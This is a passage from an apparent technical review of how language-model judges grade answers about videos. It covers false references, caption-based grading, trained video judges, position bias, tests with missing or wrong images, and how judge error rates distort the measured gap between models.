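Under lenient rules about extra detail, such as ClueProbe's, a judge has no reason to reject the invented child in the soup example. *MMOU* gives its judge a caption partly so that the judge can "verify claims and detect hallucinations", which a short reference doesn't allow.

The risk grows as answers get longer relative to their references. According to Fang and colleagues, references average one word in MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA, 1.3 words in ActivityNet-QA and 8.4 words in MMBench-Video. A stronger judge will detect extra claims that contradict the reference or each other, and it may identify some others as implausible, but an invented detail can be plausible. The low count of false acceptances in Feng and colleagues' study is weak evidence about this problem, because short factual answers leave little room for invention.

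Whether the judge is wrong to accept the invented child depends on what the score should measure. FactForm accepts an answer that is more specific than the reference but consistent with it, and it lowers the score only for a false statement about what the question asked. The soup question asks for the container, so under that rule the answer with the jar might earn full credit even if the judge knew there was no child. This is defensible if the benchmark reports how often a model finds the requested fact, but not if developers then cite the score as evidence that the model describes videos without making things up.

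### When a judge overrules the reference

Judges do not always follow the reference. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges text questions with deliberately false references. In one question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with an unrelated person. Each judge graded one answer that agreed with the original reference and one that agreed with the false one. It was supposed to accept only answers that matched the reference in the prompt, true or not.

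On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references but only 49.8% with references randomly swapped for false ones. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. The drop was especially large when the answer matched the false reference, because judges often rejected it anyway. A judge that rejected every answer under the false references would score exactly 50%, so Llama must also have accepted some answers that contradicted its reference. GPT-5 followed the references much more closely and lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

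The drop seems to occur because the false reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. It nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues chose a false reference that matched what the judge believed. It was also small for facts that change quickly, which a model is less likely to know firmly, and larger when the false reference named a famous person. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points.

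These results seem to contradict the physics study because the two studies count opposite behaviour as success. Lee and colleagues wanted judges to follow a false reference, while Yeadon and colleagues wanted them to recognise one as false. GPT-4o therefore failed Lee and colleagues' test when it correctly rejected a false science answer that matched a false reference.

The judges also differed. GPT-5 followed false references almost every time, and GPT-5.2, a later model in the same family, was among the models most misled by the false physics solutions. This suggests that newer models, at least from OpenAI, have become more likely to follow the reference. The kind of knowledge probably matters too. A model can recall a well-known scientific fact, but it has to calculate the force on the bottom of a swimming pool, and in the main physics experiments the models had to give a mark without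 writing out any reasoning.

Most video questions are more like the second case. A judge that has never received the clip has no firm knowledge of what the woman poured the soup into, so it will usually follow the reference, right or wrong. The exceptions are probably questions whose correct answers conflict with general knowledge, such as those about magic tricks, edited footage or physically impossible events. An older judge might reject a correct answer to one of these questions even though it matches a correct reference. Liu and colleagues, whose benchmark includes a basketball that bounces impossibly, forbid their judge to answer the question itself or use outside knowledge. With GPT-4o as judge, an instruction like that might not be enough, but their judge does not receive the question either, so it has less basis for forming its own answer.

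General knowledge is least likely to help the judge when the wrong reference is plausible, like the bowl in the soup example, because the reference then doesn't conflict with that knowledge.

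## The case for showing the judge the video

A text-only judge cannot tell whether a reference is wrong or whether an extra detail is true, because the evidence is in the video. A judge that sees the right frames can determine both. It can also distinguish between two answers that match the reference equally well. If the reference is "jar" and two models answer "a jar with a metal lid" and "a jar with a cork", at most one of them is right, but a text-only judge has only the wording to judge by.

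### Giving the judge a caption instead

Grading from frames costs more than grading from text, so some researchers compromise by giving a text-only judge a caption of the video. Zhang, Gui and colleagues needed scores for about 120,000 answers to pick preference pairs for DPO. GPT-4V, which could grade from the frames, cost $30 per million tokens, 20 times as much as the text-only ChatGPT. So they had GPT-4V write a detailed caption from ten frames of each video, then gave ChatGPT the caption, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. ChatGPT explained its judgment and gave a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

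Researchers tested this design by having GPT-4V grade some of the same answers as ChatGPT, but directly from the video frames. They took 200 videos from each of three sources, with one question and two answers per video. Both answers received GPT-4V scores for 490 of the 600 videos. ChatGPT's scores averaged 2.9 and GPT-4V's averaged 3.5, with a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Excluding ties, the two judges preferred the same answer more than 70% of the time. The researchers call this "robust alignment" in their paper's abstract, but in the main text they conclude only that the findings "cautiously support" the method.

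The cautious wording fits the evidence better. Two judges who picked answers at random would agree half the time, so 70% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.4. The sample also made agreement easier. ChatGPT had already preferred one answer in every pair, which excluded the pairs that were hard for it to separate. Leaving out ties then removed the pairs that GPT-4V scored equally.

GPT-4V was also a poor check on its own captions. If it mistook a jar for a bowl when writing a caption, it could easily make the same mistake when grading from the frames, and the two judges would agree on a wrong verdict. ChatGPT had written the training questions and reference answers from the same captions. Such questions rarely concern anything a caption leaves out, so the test avoided the cases where a caption proxy is weakest.

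GPT-4V received neither the caption nor the reference answer, although its prompt told it to compare the model's answer with the reference. Some of the disagreement between the judges may come from this rather than from faults in the captions. No person rated the answers, so the test cannot show which judge was right when they disagreed.

*CineMME* uses a more recent version of this design. It asks 316 open-ended questions about short narrative clips, none much longer than five minutes, and a text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each answer from 0 to 10. According to the main text, the judge compares the answers with human-verified reference answers. In the appendix prompt, the judge also receives the caption and is told to treat any visual or audio detail that contradicts it as a hallucination. If the caption is wrong, a model that describes the clip correctly can lose marks. The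 paper describes human checks of the speech transcripts, timestamps, speakers, questions and answers, but not of the captions.

The rule does not specify how the judge should treat details that the caption omits, such as the child in the soup example. Applied literally, it lets an invented detail pass, but a judge that treated everything outside the caption as invented would also reject true details. The benchmark's subject matter makes omissions likely. Its largest group of open-ended questions, 98 of the 316, tests perception, including subtle visual details and counts, and another 66 concern sound. One of its multiple-choice questions depends on whether a noise is metal scraping or a shoe scuffing the floor. To grade an open-ended question like that, the judge would need a caption that described the noise precisely.

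In a check on 110 answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.758 with the average of two human experts' scores, while the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.752 with each other. Averaging two people's scores removes some of their individual quirks, so these figures don't show that the judge is as reliable as a person. The judge's correlations with the individual experts were 0.753 and 0.659. The experts also used the same scoring rubric as the judge. If they treated the caption as the truth too, their agreement with the judge would not reveal errors in the caption. A second text-only judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed more closely with the first (0.808), but both worked from the same text, so any gaps in it affected both.

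### Training a judge to watch the video

*VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained two small video judges and compared them with larger video judges and with text-only judges that received captions. The small judges needed many examples of good and bad answers, which a generator model and an evaluator model produced in a loop.

They began with 25,000 examples from public datasets, each consisting of a video, an instruction and a good response, which counts as a 5. The generator then wrote four worse responses, meant to deserve ratings of 4, 3, 2 and 1. In the example in the prompt, the good response describes a step exercise class in which the main woman stops and walks towards the camera. The response rated 4 changes little, and the one rated 1 describes a cooking demonstration.

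The evaluator rates each response and explains its rating. The loop keeps a response if

$$|r - \hat{r}| \le \alpha$$

Here r is the intended rating, r̂ is the evaluator's rating, and α is the largest difference allowed. If the difference exceeds α, the generator rewrites the response using the evaluator's explanation, and the loop repeats until the response passes or the attempts run out. Waheed and colleagues kept the 20,765 instructions with a full set of five responses, which gave them 103,825 rated examples.

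They used these examples to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open multimodal model. The resulting judges, VideoJudge-3B and VideoJudge-7B, receive the instruction, a response, and one video frame per second, up to 180 frames in the tests. They write a short explanation and then rate the response from 1 to 5. They do not receive a reference answer, so they have to rely on the video.

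The text-only judges in the comparison came from the Qwen3 family. Instead of frames, they received detailed captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Waheed and colleagues tested all the judges on four sets:

- The LLaVA set and the Video-ChatGPT set contain responses that the generator and evaluator produced for videos from two existing datasets. The table gives the correlation between each judge's ranking of the responses and the ranking by intended rating.
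- VATEX-Eval contains human ratings of video captions. The table gives the root-mean-square error, for which lower is better.
- The LongVideoBench set contains correct and incorrect options from multiple-choice questions. The table gives a measure of how consistently a judge rated the correct option higher, and the average difference between the two ratings.

| Judge | Input | LLaVA set | Video-ChatGPT set | VATEX error | LongVideoBench, correct rated higher | LongVideoBench, rating gap |
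|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Caption | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Caption | 0.78 | 0.61 | 2.18 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B | Caption | 0.72 | 0.58 | 2.42 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Caption | 0.73 | 0.61 | 2.06 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-14B | Caption | 0.69 | 0.58 | 2.38 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Frames | 0.63 | 0.51 | 2.27 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Frames | 0.77 | 0.65 | 2.36 | 0.57 | 0.35 |
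| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.43 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Frames | 0.80 | 0.76 | 1.40 | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| VideoJudge-3B | Frames | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.33 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| VideoJudge-7B | Frames | 0.78 | 0.74 | 1.46 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The two largest video judges did better than every text-only judge on all five measures. The advantage is clearest on LongVideoBench, where they rated correct options more than a point above incorrect ones on average, while the best text-only judge in the table had a gap of 0.71. Letting Qwen3-1.7B reason at length before grading raised its gap to 0.86, still well below the two video judges' gaps.

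Smaller judges that saw the video did not always do better than text-only judges. On the LLaVA set, the text-only Qwen3-1.7B had the same correlation as VideoJudge-7B, 0.78, and did slightly better than the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On LongVideoBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B favoured the correct option less consistently than any of the text-only judges. Waheed and colleagues conclude that giving the judge video is crucial, but their results support this only for the larger models. A good caption can be more useful to a small judge than frames it interprets poorly.

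They also report that VideoJudge-7B outperforms the 32B and 72B models on three of the four sets, but this depends on the measure. Its rating gap on LongVideoBench is the widest in the table, and its ratings on the LLaVA set were off by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.61 for the 72B model. But the 72B model ranked responses more accurately on the LLaVA and Video-ChatGPT sets and favoured the correct LongVideoBench option more consistently.

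### Other explanations for the VideoJudge results

The two video judges that did best were both larger than the largest text-only judge, which had 14 billion parameters. Size alone probably doesn't explain their lead, because the text-only judges didn't improve steadily with size. Their correlation on the LLaVA set fell from 0.78 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.69 at 14 billion.

The captions make comparisons between judges of similar size hard to interpret. A small text-only judge read captions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B had to interpret the frames itself. But any omissions and errors in those captions also reached the text-only judges, whereas the 72B model could look at the frames again when it graded a response. The Qwen3 and Qwen2.5-VL families also differ in their training. A cleaner experiment would have Qwen2.5-VL-72B grade the same responses twice, once from the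 frames and once from its own captions.

Another problem is that the test responses in the LLaVA and Video-ChatGPT sets came from the same kind of loop as VideoJudge's training data, except that the evaluator's rating had to match the intended rating exactly. VideoJudge had therefore already learned what a 2 or a 4 looked like in this kind of data, which gave it an advantage over the other judges.

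The loop may also have favoured the text-only judges. The paper's equations list the video as an input to the generator and the evaluator, but the prompts it reprints supply the good response and a written description of the video. If Waheed and colleagues used those prompts as printed, the intended ratings came from a form of caption proxy. A true detail missing from the description could then have counted as an error, and the two sets could not be used to find out what a caption misses. VideoJudge would also have learned to reproduce text-based ratings, even though its input included video frames.

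LongVideoBench and VATEX-Eval avoid this problem because their correct options and human ratings came from independent sources. But the clips in the LongVideoBench set have a median length of 16.8 seconds and none lasts five minutes, so the results are not evidence about judging long videos. The set also has only 280 videos, so the difference between 0.71 for the 72B model and 0.67 for the best text-only judge could be due to chance. On VATEX-Eval, the smallest text-only judge's error was almost as low as the 72B model's. That judge barely distinguished right from wrong answers on LongVideoBench, so it may have kept its error low by giving middling ratings.

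### Choosing between two answers

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether video judges could pick the better of two responses. One test used VideoAutoArena, a set of response pairs labeled with human preferences. When the judges gave only a choice, Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with people on 89.8% of the pairs, VideoJudge-7B on 87.5% and the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 71.4%. The 32B model's agreement fell from 90.6% to 80.8% when it had to explain its reasoning first.

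These results show that a good video judge can predict people's preferences, but not how much the video contributes, because no text-only judge was tested. People may prefer an answer because it is clearer or more detailed, which a judge can tell from the text alone.

Another test used 250 pairs of responses with intended ratings of 2 and 3, the ratings the generator and evaluator disagreed about most often. Two annotators received the video, a description of it and both responses. They agreed on 94.8% of the pairs (kappa 0.90), and their choices matched the intended order 92.4% and 93.6% of the time. Because the annotators could watch the clips, this is better evidence of accuracy than the earlier studies in which people compared only an answer and a reference. On the 237 pairs where the annotators agreed, VideoJudge-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B each picked the response they preferred 93.3% of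 the time.

The wording of the responses may have made some of these choices easier. Several of the weaker responses in the paper include remarks such as "it's hard to see what's really happening", which a judge could mark down without any video. Waheed and colleagues did not test a judge that had neither frames nor a caption, so it isn't clear how often the wording alone was enough to decide.

Without a reference to indicate how much the question was meant to cover, a video judge must also decide how complete an answer needs to be. One question in the paper asks what a man is wearing while he climbs a rock, and the reference names a single grey garment. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B was prompted to write its own marking scheme for the question, the scheme required a tank top, shorts, climbing shoes, a harness and a rope for full marks. Under that scheme, "a grey tank top" would lose marks for omitting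 items that the annotator did not consider part of the answer.

### Checking the references before grading

Benchmark builders can also use the video to find faulty reference answers before evaluating any model. *VideoMemBench* does this for 2,476 questions about 326 videos.

Gemini 3.5 Flash writes each question and reference answer from a chosen part of the video and records the interval that contains the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 receives only the frames from that interval. It compares its own answer with the reference and checks whether the frames contradict any facts in the question. For multiple-choice questions, it must also confirm that exactly one option is correct. A reference passes only if the frames clearly show the fact it states. If the reference fails, Gemini rewrites the question and answer using Claude's explanation. After a second failure in a row, that part of the dialogue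 goes back for replanning.

When the writer and the checker are models from different companies, they are less likely to share a mistake than when GPT-4V checked scores based on its own captions. The recorded interval also helps with long videos, because the checker can look closely at the part that matters. The models under test receive 128 frames spread across the whole video, which is about one every 11 minutes for the longest video, at more than 23 hours.

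The same restriction means the checker can miss evidence outside the interval. If a woman fills a jar twice and the interval covers only one of those times, a reference of "once" could pass. Claude is also told to answer before reading the reference, but the reference is in the same message. A language model processes the whole message before it writes anything, so the reference can still influence its answer. The false solutions in the physics study show how strong that influence can be. Withholding the reference until the checker has answered would remove this risk.

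*VideoMemBench* does hold back the reference in its human review, where software revealed it only after the expert had answered the question. Eight experts checked every dialogue against the videos and revised or removed faulty items. The paper doesn't report how many references Claude or the experts rejected, so we can't tell how many errors the frame check caught or how many it left for people to find.

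Checking the references does not verify details that a model adds to a correct answer. Each model may invent different details, so a person or another model has to check each answer's details against the video, unless the benchmark keeps answers too short to include many.

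## Whether judges use the video they are shown

A judge can check an answer's details against the video only if it uses the frames it receives, and the main objection to video judges is that they may not. A judge could receive the soup clip and still pass "a bowl" because soup usually goes into bowls. Good results on ordinary answers don't rule this out, since the more plausible answer is often the correct one. To test whether a judge uses the frames, researchers have to remove or change them and see whether the verdicts change, and few studies of video judges have done that.

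### Judges that give nearly every answer a 4

In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had five video models answer questions from CVRR-ES, a set of 2,400 open-ended questions about 217 short videos. Five video judges then rated the answers from 1 to 5. The questions fall into eleven categories, two of which ask about things that never happen in the video. For example, one question asks how children interact with the flowers in a video that contains neither children nor flowers.

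The table shows the average rating over the eleven categories for two of the models that answered the questions. The last row comes from a debate between language models that had the reference answer but no video.

| Judge | Input | GPT-4o mini's answers | LLaMA-VID's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Video | 3.82 | 3.98 |
| LLaMA-VID | Video | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| InternVL2 | Video | 3.45 | 3.38 |
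| GPT-4o mini | Video | 3.10 | 2.66 |
| GPT-4o | Video | 3.38 | 2.18 |
| Debate | Reference answer | 2.71 | 1.60 |

Video-LLaVA rated nearly every answer a 4, so it can't have been using the video to tell right answers from wrong ones. On questions like the one about the children and flowers, it gave LLaMA-VID's answers an average of 3.96, compared with 1.92 from GPT-4o and 1.17 from the debate. In a second experiment, with questions from the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, 3,917 of its 4,000 ratings were 4s. Fine-tuning Video-LLaVA improved its ratings only slightly.

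Pooling the judges did not help either. Liu and Zhang gave GPT-4o the reviews of four mostly weaker judges before it gave its own rating. They measured agreement with the debate using a weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. GPT-4o's average kappa across the categories was 0.41 on its own and 0.23 with the other reviews. The average kappa was 0.30 when the pool included only the judges that had agreed best with the debate in each category.

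These kappas measure how closely each judge agreed with the debate, not whether it was right about the video. The debaters were GPT-3.5 and a text-only GPT-4o, and Liu and Zhang assumed their verdict was the most reliable available. No person rated the answers. If GPT-4o watched a clip and correctly rejected a wrong reference, its kappa would fall. Its kappa may also have been higher because the same model took part in the debate. The study therefore can't show that text-only judging is right. It also can't show how much GPT-4o relied on the frames, because GPT-4o never graded as a video judge without them. Video-LLaVA's uniform 4s are a fault whether or not the debate's verdicts were right.

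### A test built from visible errors

In *PlaylistEval*, Islam and Song (2026) tried to build a test that a judge could not pass without watching. They collected about 100 hours of YouTube videos in each of seven areas, including history, drama and podcasts. Gemini-3-Flash watched two segments of up to 30 minutes each, then wrote a question that needs evidence from both and a correct answer of three to five paragraphs. Other checks removed questions that models could answer from transcripts or from memory.

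Gemini then wrote four wrong versions of each answer by adding errors that only a viewer could notice, such as a wrong colour, gesture or on-screen label. It kept the length, tone and structure similar and made the errors progressively more serious. Each set of five answers had to pass two checks:

- Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to rank the five answers from text alone. The set failed if both recovered the intended order.
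- Qwen-3.7-Plus, which had the video and a record of the errors, had to put the four wrong answers in the intended order.

Any two answers from a set can form a pair, and the judge has to choose the better answer. Islam and Song dropped the pairs that two small video judges both got right, then sampled 630 of the rest. Because no judge can process 100 hours of video, a search program picks the 64 half-minute chunks that best match the question. The judge receives two frames from each chunk, plus the sound or a transcript.

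The best of 17 judges, Gemini-3.7-Flash, chose the intended answer in 75.4% of pairs. On a sample of 152 pairs, 93.0% of human ratings agreed with the intended choice. VideoJudge-7B, which Waheed and colleagues trained to evaluate answers about videos, scored 47.8%, no better than guessing.

Some of these differences come from the design of the test. The human raters received the key moments from the two segments, with the differences between the answers underlined, while the judges depended on the search program. Dropping pairs that were easy for small video judges also lowers the scores of similar models. VideoJudge's result is good evidence that it can't handle this task, but little evidence of how well it grades short clips.

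### How much the judges could tell from text

Islam and Song found that removing either the frames or the transcript lowered judges' scores by only 2 to 7 percentage points. Qwen-3.7-Flash scored 67.5% with both, so even a seven-point loss would leave it at about 60%, rather than the 50% expected if wrong answers could not be identified without the video. The frames helped, but much of the stronger judges' advantage over guessing probably came from the text.

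The text-only check allows this because it is lenient. A set fails only if both text-only judges pick the one correct ranking of its five answers out of 120 possible rankings. A judge could order nine of the ten pairs of answers correctly and reverse only the tenth, and the set would still pass.

Answer length is one possible clue. The longer answer was better in 41.7% of the 630 pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer could be right up to 58.3% of the time, depending on how many pairs tie in length. Nine of the 17 judges scored below 58.3%.

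### Finding the evidence and seeing it

A judge can also fail because it was never shown the deciding moment. Islam and Song looked for the cause of each error in 100 pairs that the strongest judges got wrong.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Did the judge receive the deciding frame? |
|---|---|---|
| The search program missed the evidence | About 61% | No |
| The search found the right chunk, but the sampled frames missed the moment | About 15% | No |
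| Other material misled the judge | About 16% | Yes |
| The judge misread the frame | About 6% | Yes |
| The intended ranking was faulty | About 2% | Not applicable |

In about three-quarters of these cases, the judge did not have the evidence. One question depended on an on-screen label reading "spiny dogfish", which did not appear in any of the 128 frames. The judges instead relied on the transcript, which named a different species in an unrelated passage. In another case, a frame clearly showed a thermometer reading 164, yet three of the four strongest judges preferred an answer that described it wrongly.

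Better searching would solve only part of the problem. Limiting the search to the two correct segments raised Qwen-3.7-Flash's accuracy from 67.5% to 73.6%, removing about a fifth of its errors, and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's from 59.5% to 63.9%. But two segments can still last an hour, and 128 frames leave most of an hour unseen. Giving Flash-Lite sharper frames raised its accuracy by at most 1.3 points, so missing evidence may be a bigger problem than illegible detail.

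The prompt does not allow ties, so a judge without the deciding frame has to choose by plausibility or guess. This is different from ignoring a frame it did receive. A benchmark could largely avoid the problem of missing frames by recording where the evidence is, as *VideoMemBench* does, and giving the judge that part of the video.

### Verdicts that change with the order of the answers

A judge that bases its verdict on the video should prefer the same answer whether it comes first or second. Islam and Song tested this by rerunning the benchmark with the two answers swapped.

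| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped order | Preferred a different answer after the swap | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 74.4% | 75.9% | 14.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.4% | 76.7% | 21.6% | 65.2% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 59.5% | 62.5% | 47.5% | 37.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 59.6% | 59.8% | 49.1% | 35.1% |

The two weaker judges changed their preference on about half the pairs, the rate expected from random choice. They chose the first answer about 70% of the time. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the problem.

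*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found position bias on shorter videos too. Its benchmark, Video Understanding Reward Bench, contains 2,100 pairs of long responses, and only one response in each pair has the correct final answer. Judges that compare responses saw each pair eight times, with the order randomly swapped. The researchers measured position bias as the gap between how often a judge chose the first response and how often it chose the second. The gap was 20.1 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 40.1 for the open model MiMo-VL-7B.

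Repeating the comparison also changes what counts as chance. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it picks the correct response more than four times out of eight, so a four-four split is an error. A judge that tossed a coin would therefore score

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\binom{8}{4}}{2^8}\right) \approx 36.3\%$$

Wei and colleagues compare the results with a 50% baseline. This makes judges that compare two responses look worse than they are, because the order of the responses matters for them and chance is below 50%. Flex-Judge, which was trained on text, scored 37.3%, about what guessing would score, while GPT-5.2 scored 62.9%, well above chance. Order doesn't matter for judges that score each response separately, so chance for them is still 50%. The best of these was the researchers' own VideoDRM, at 63.8%.

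### Benchmarks of shorter clips

Evidence is easier to find in shorter videos, but the two main benchmarks of judges on such videos never test a judge without frames. In Wei and colleagues' benchmark, 85% of the 440 videos last five minutes or less. The scores don't show whether the judges' errors come from misreading the video or from favouring the more convincing explanation. GPT-5.2 received at most 16 frames per video, so it may also have missed brief events.

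*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 pairs of responses about videos of up to ten minutes. Gemini-2.5-Pro was the most accurate at 63.6%, while GPT-4o scored 57.0%. The researchers filtered most of the perception, knowledge and reasoning questions, removing any that a strong model could answer without the video. This filter does not test whether a judge can choose between the two responses without watching.

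Judging by plausibility may also be a poor strategy here, because the researchers removed questions that a model's best guess got right without the video. On the questions that remain, an obvious guess tends to be wrong. This could help explain why one small model, Phi-3.5-Vision, scored 7.75% on short perception questions, where random guessing would give 50%. The score alone doesn't prove that Phi judged by plausibility, because the researchers also removed questions that a small video model answered correctly, and Phi may sometimes have failed to give a usable verdict.

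The filter did not apply to the 351 safety pairs, in which the better response avoids giving harmful help. In one example, the better response is a standard refusal, which a judge could recognise without the video. LLaVA-Critic-72B chose correctly in 88.0% of the safety pairs. Excluding these pairs would lower its overall accuracy from 63.0% to about 56%, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's would stay at about 64%.

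The study always gave judges at least one frame of the video. LLaVA-Critic-72B scored 52.0% with one frame and 63.0% with 64, so it did use the additional frames. Adding frames helped Qwen2.5-VL less, and the accuracy of its 72B version on safety pairs fell by 6% as the number of frames rose from 2 to 64. But one frame can show the setting and the people in it, so we can't infer from these results how the judges would have done with no video.

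### What happens when the picture is missing or wrong

Researchers have tested this more thoroughly with still images. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, had 26 multimodal judges score responses to questions about images from 1 to 10. The judges then scored the same responses after the researchers had removed or replaced the image, the question or both. The main measure is the share of the possible drop in score that actually occurred:

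$$\mathrm{BD}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(y-\hat y,0)}{y-1}\right]$$

Here y is the original score and ŷ is the score after the change. A fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives 1. The average leaves out responses that originally scored 1, because their scores can't fall.

| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | No question | Black image and no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
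| Claude Opus 4.5, with reasoning | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Average of all judges | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Some judges barely lowered their scores when the image was removed. GPT-5.1 kept most of its original score even without both the image and the question. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the two best video judges in Waheed and colleagues' comparison, reacted little even to an unrelated image. The judges were much better at noticing that a response didn't fit the question than that it didn't fit the image. When the researchers swapped in an unrelated question, the average was 0.98.

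A judge shown a black image has nothing to check the response against, so what score it should give is debatable. Lee, Park and Im repeated the test with three judges that could also answer "N/A". The judges did so for 6.5% to 26.1% of the samples, and their overall results changed little. Telling the three judges to examine each input in turn raised their scores by 0.01 to 0.07 on an overall reliability scale from 0 to 1, which also rewards ignoring harmless changes.

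An unrelated image is a better test than a black one, because a judge can notice that an image is missing even if it cannot interpret the images it receives. According to *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), four proprietary judges changed 77% of their verdicts when given a blank image but only 57% when given the wrong image. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 90% and 33%. In *MM-JudgeBias*, the same model reacted more strongly to the wrong image than to a black one, so the result also depends on the questions and on how researchers measure the change.

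Most image judges make some use of the picture. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that replacing the image with a blank one made judges worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and test condition. These studies used still images, so they show that judges can neglect visual evidence, but not how often judges neglect video.

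### What would show that a judge looked

The table compares the tests in the five main studies. Only one study tested video judges with the frames removed, and none gave them the wrong video.

| Study | Material | Judge without visual evidence | Judge with the wrong visuals | Same pair in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang | Short videos | No | No | Not applicable, answers rated singly |
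| Islam and Song | About 100 hours per subject area | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | Mostly videos under five minutes | No | No | Yes |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues | Videos up to ten minutes | No, one frame at least | No | Only in tests with repeated judgments |
| Lee, Park and Im | Still images | Yes, black image | Yes | Yes, in a separate test |

A stronger test would use the same two answers with two different videos. Suppose someone films the soup scene twice, once with a glass jar and once with a bowl, and the judge chooses between "a glass jar" and "a bowl" for each clip. A judge that always chooses the more plausible answer will choose the same one both times and be right about only one clip. Clues in the wording can't help it, because the wording is identical. The most useful figure is the share of clip pairs on which the judge is right both times. It would be zero for a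 judge that always gave the same answer for both clips, and 25% on average for one that chose at random.

The judge must also receive the frames that show the container. Otherwise, the test measures the search or the sampling. Someone should confirm for every clip that these frames are included. The judge should grade each pair of answers in both orders. Running the same judge without frames would show how much it can work out from the text alone. Islam and Song used text-only judges to reject whole sets, but reporting those judges' accuracy on the final pairs would be more informative.

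Editing a video is another way to change the evidence while keeping everything else the same. *VibeVideoBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos that AI agents make by writing code, tests its judge by adding defects such as blur, a frozen picture or delayed sound without telling the judge. The judge tended to miss mismatches between sound and picture. Copies that were re-encoded without any defect scored 0.12 points higher on average than the originals. Without those copies, a researcher could mistake a change that small for a response to the defect.

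## How judge errors enlarge or shrink the gap between two models

A judge's errors make a single model's score inaccurate, but most papers report scores to compare models. A comparison can still be valid despite large errors if the judge makes them equally often on both models' answers, but even small errors can make it misleading if they are more frequent for one model.

Let p be a model's true accuracy, t the probability that the judge accepts a correct answer, and f the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The measured score m is the share of answers the judge accepts, rightly or wrongly:

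$$m = tp + f(1-p)$$

If an SFT model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and the judge has t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the judge accepts 45 of the correct answers and 5 of the wrong ones. The measured score is 50%, which equals the true accuracy only because the two kinds of error cancel. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The measured score is correct when the true accuracy is f / (f + 1 − t), which is 50% here and would be 75% if f were 0.3.

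### When the judge treats both models alike

Now suppose preference tuning raises the model's true accuracy to 55% and leaves t and f unchanged. The judge accepts 49.5 correct answers and 4.5 wrong ones on average, for a score of 54%. The true gain is 5 points and the measured gain is 4. In general, for an SFT model A and a tuned model B,

$$m_B - m_A = (t-f)(p_B-p_A)$$

For any imperfect judge, t − f is less than 1, so the measured gain is smaller than the true gain. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.6, the measured gain would be 1.5 points, which chance could easily hide or reverse in a test of 1,000 questions. But as long as t is greater than f, the better model still scores higher on average.

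This is the favourable case for text-only judges. Epidemiologists have a similar rule for studies that misrecord who was exposed to a substance. Equal error rates usually pull the measured effect towards zero, while unequal rates can push it either way, according to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency.

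### When it does not

Tuning can change a model's writing style as well as its accuracy. If its wrong answers start to sound more like the references, f may rise. If its correct answers include more true details that the references lack, a strict judge may reject more of them, which would lower t. The table shows how these changes affect the measured gain when the true gain stays at 5 points.

| Effect of tuning on the judge's errors | t | f | Correct answers accepted, out of 55 | Wrong answers accepted, out of 45 | Measured score | Measured gain |
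|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 49.5 | 4.5 | 54% | 4 points |
| Wrong answers sound like references | 0.9 | 0.25 | 49.5 | 11.25 | 60.75% | 10.75 points |
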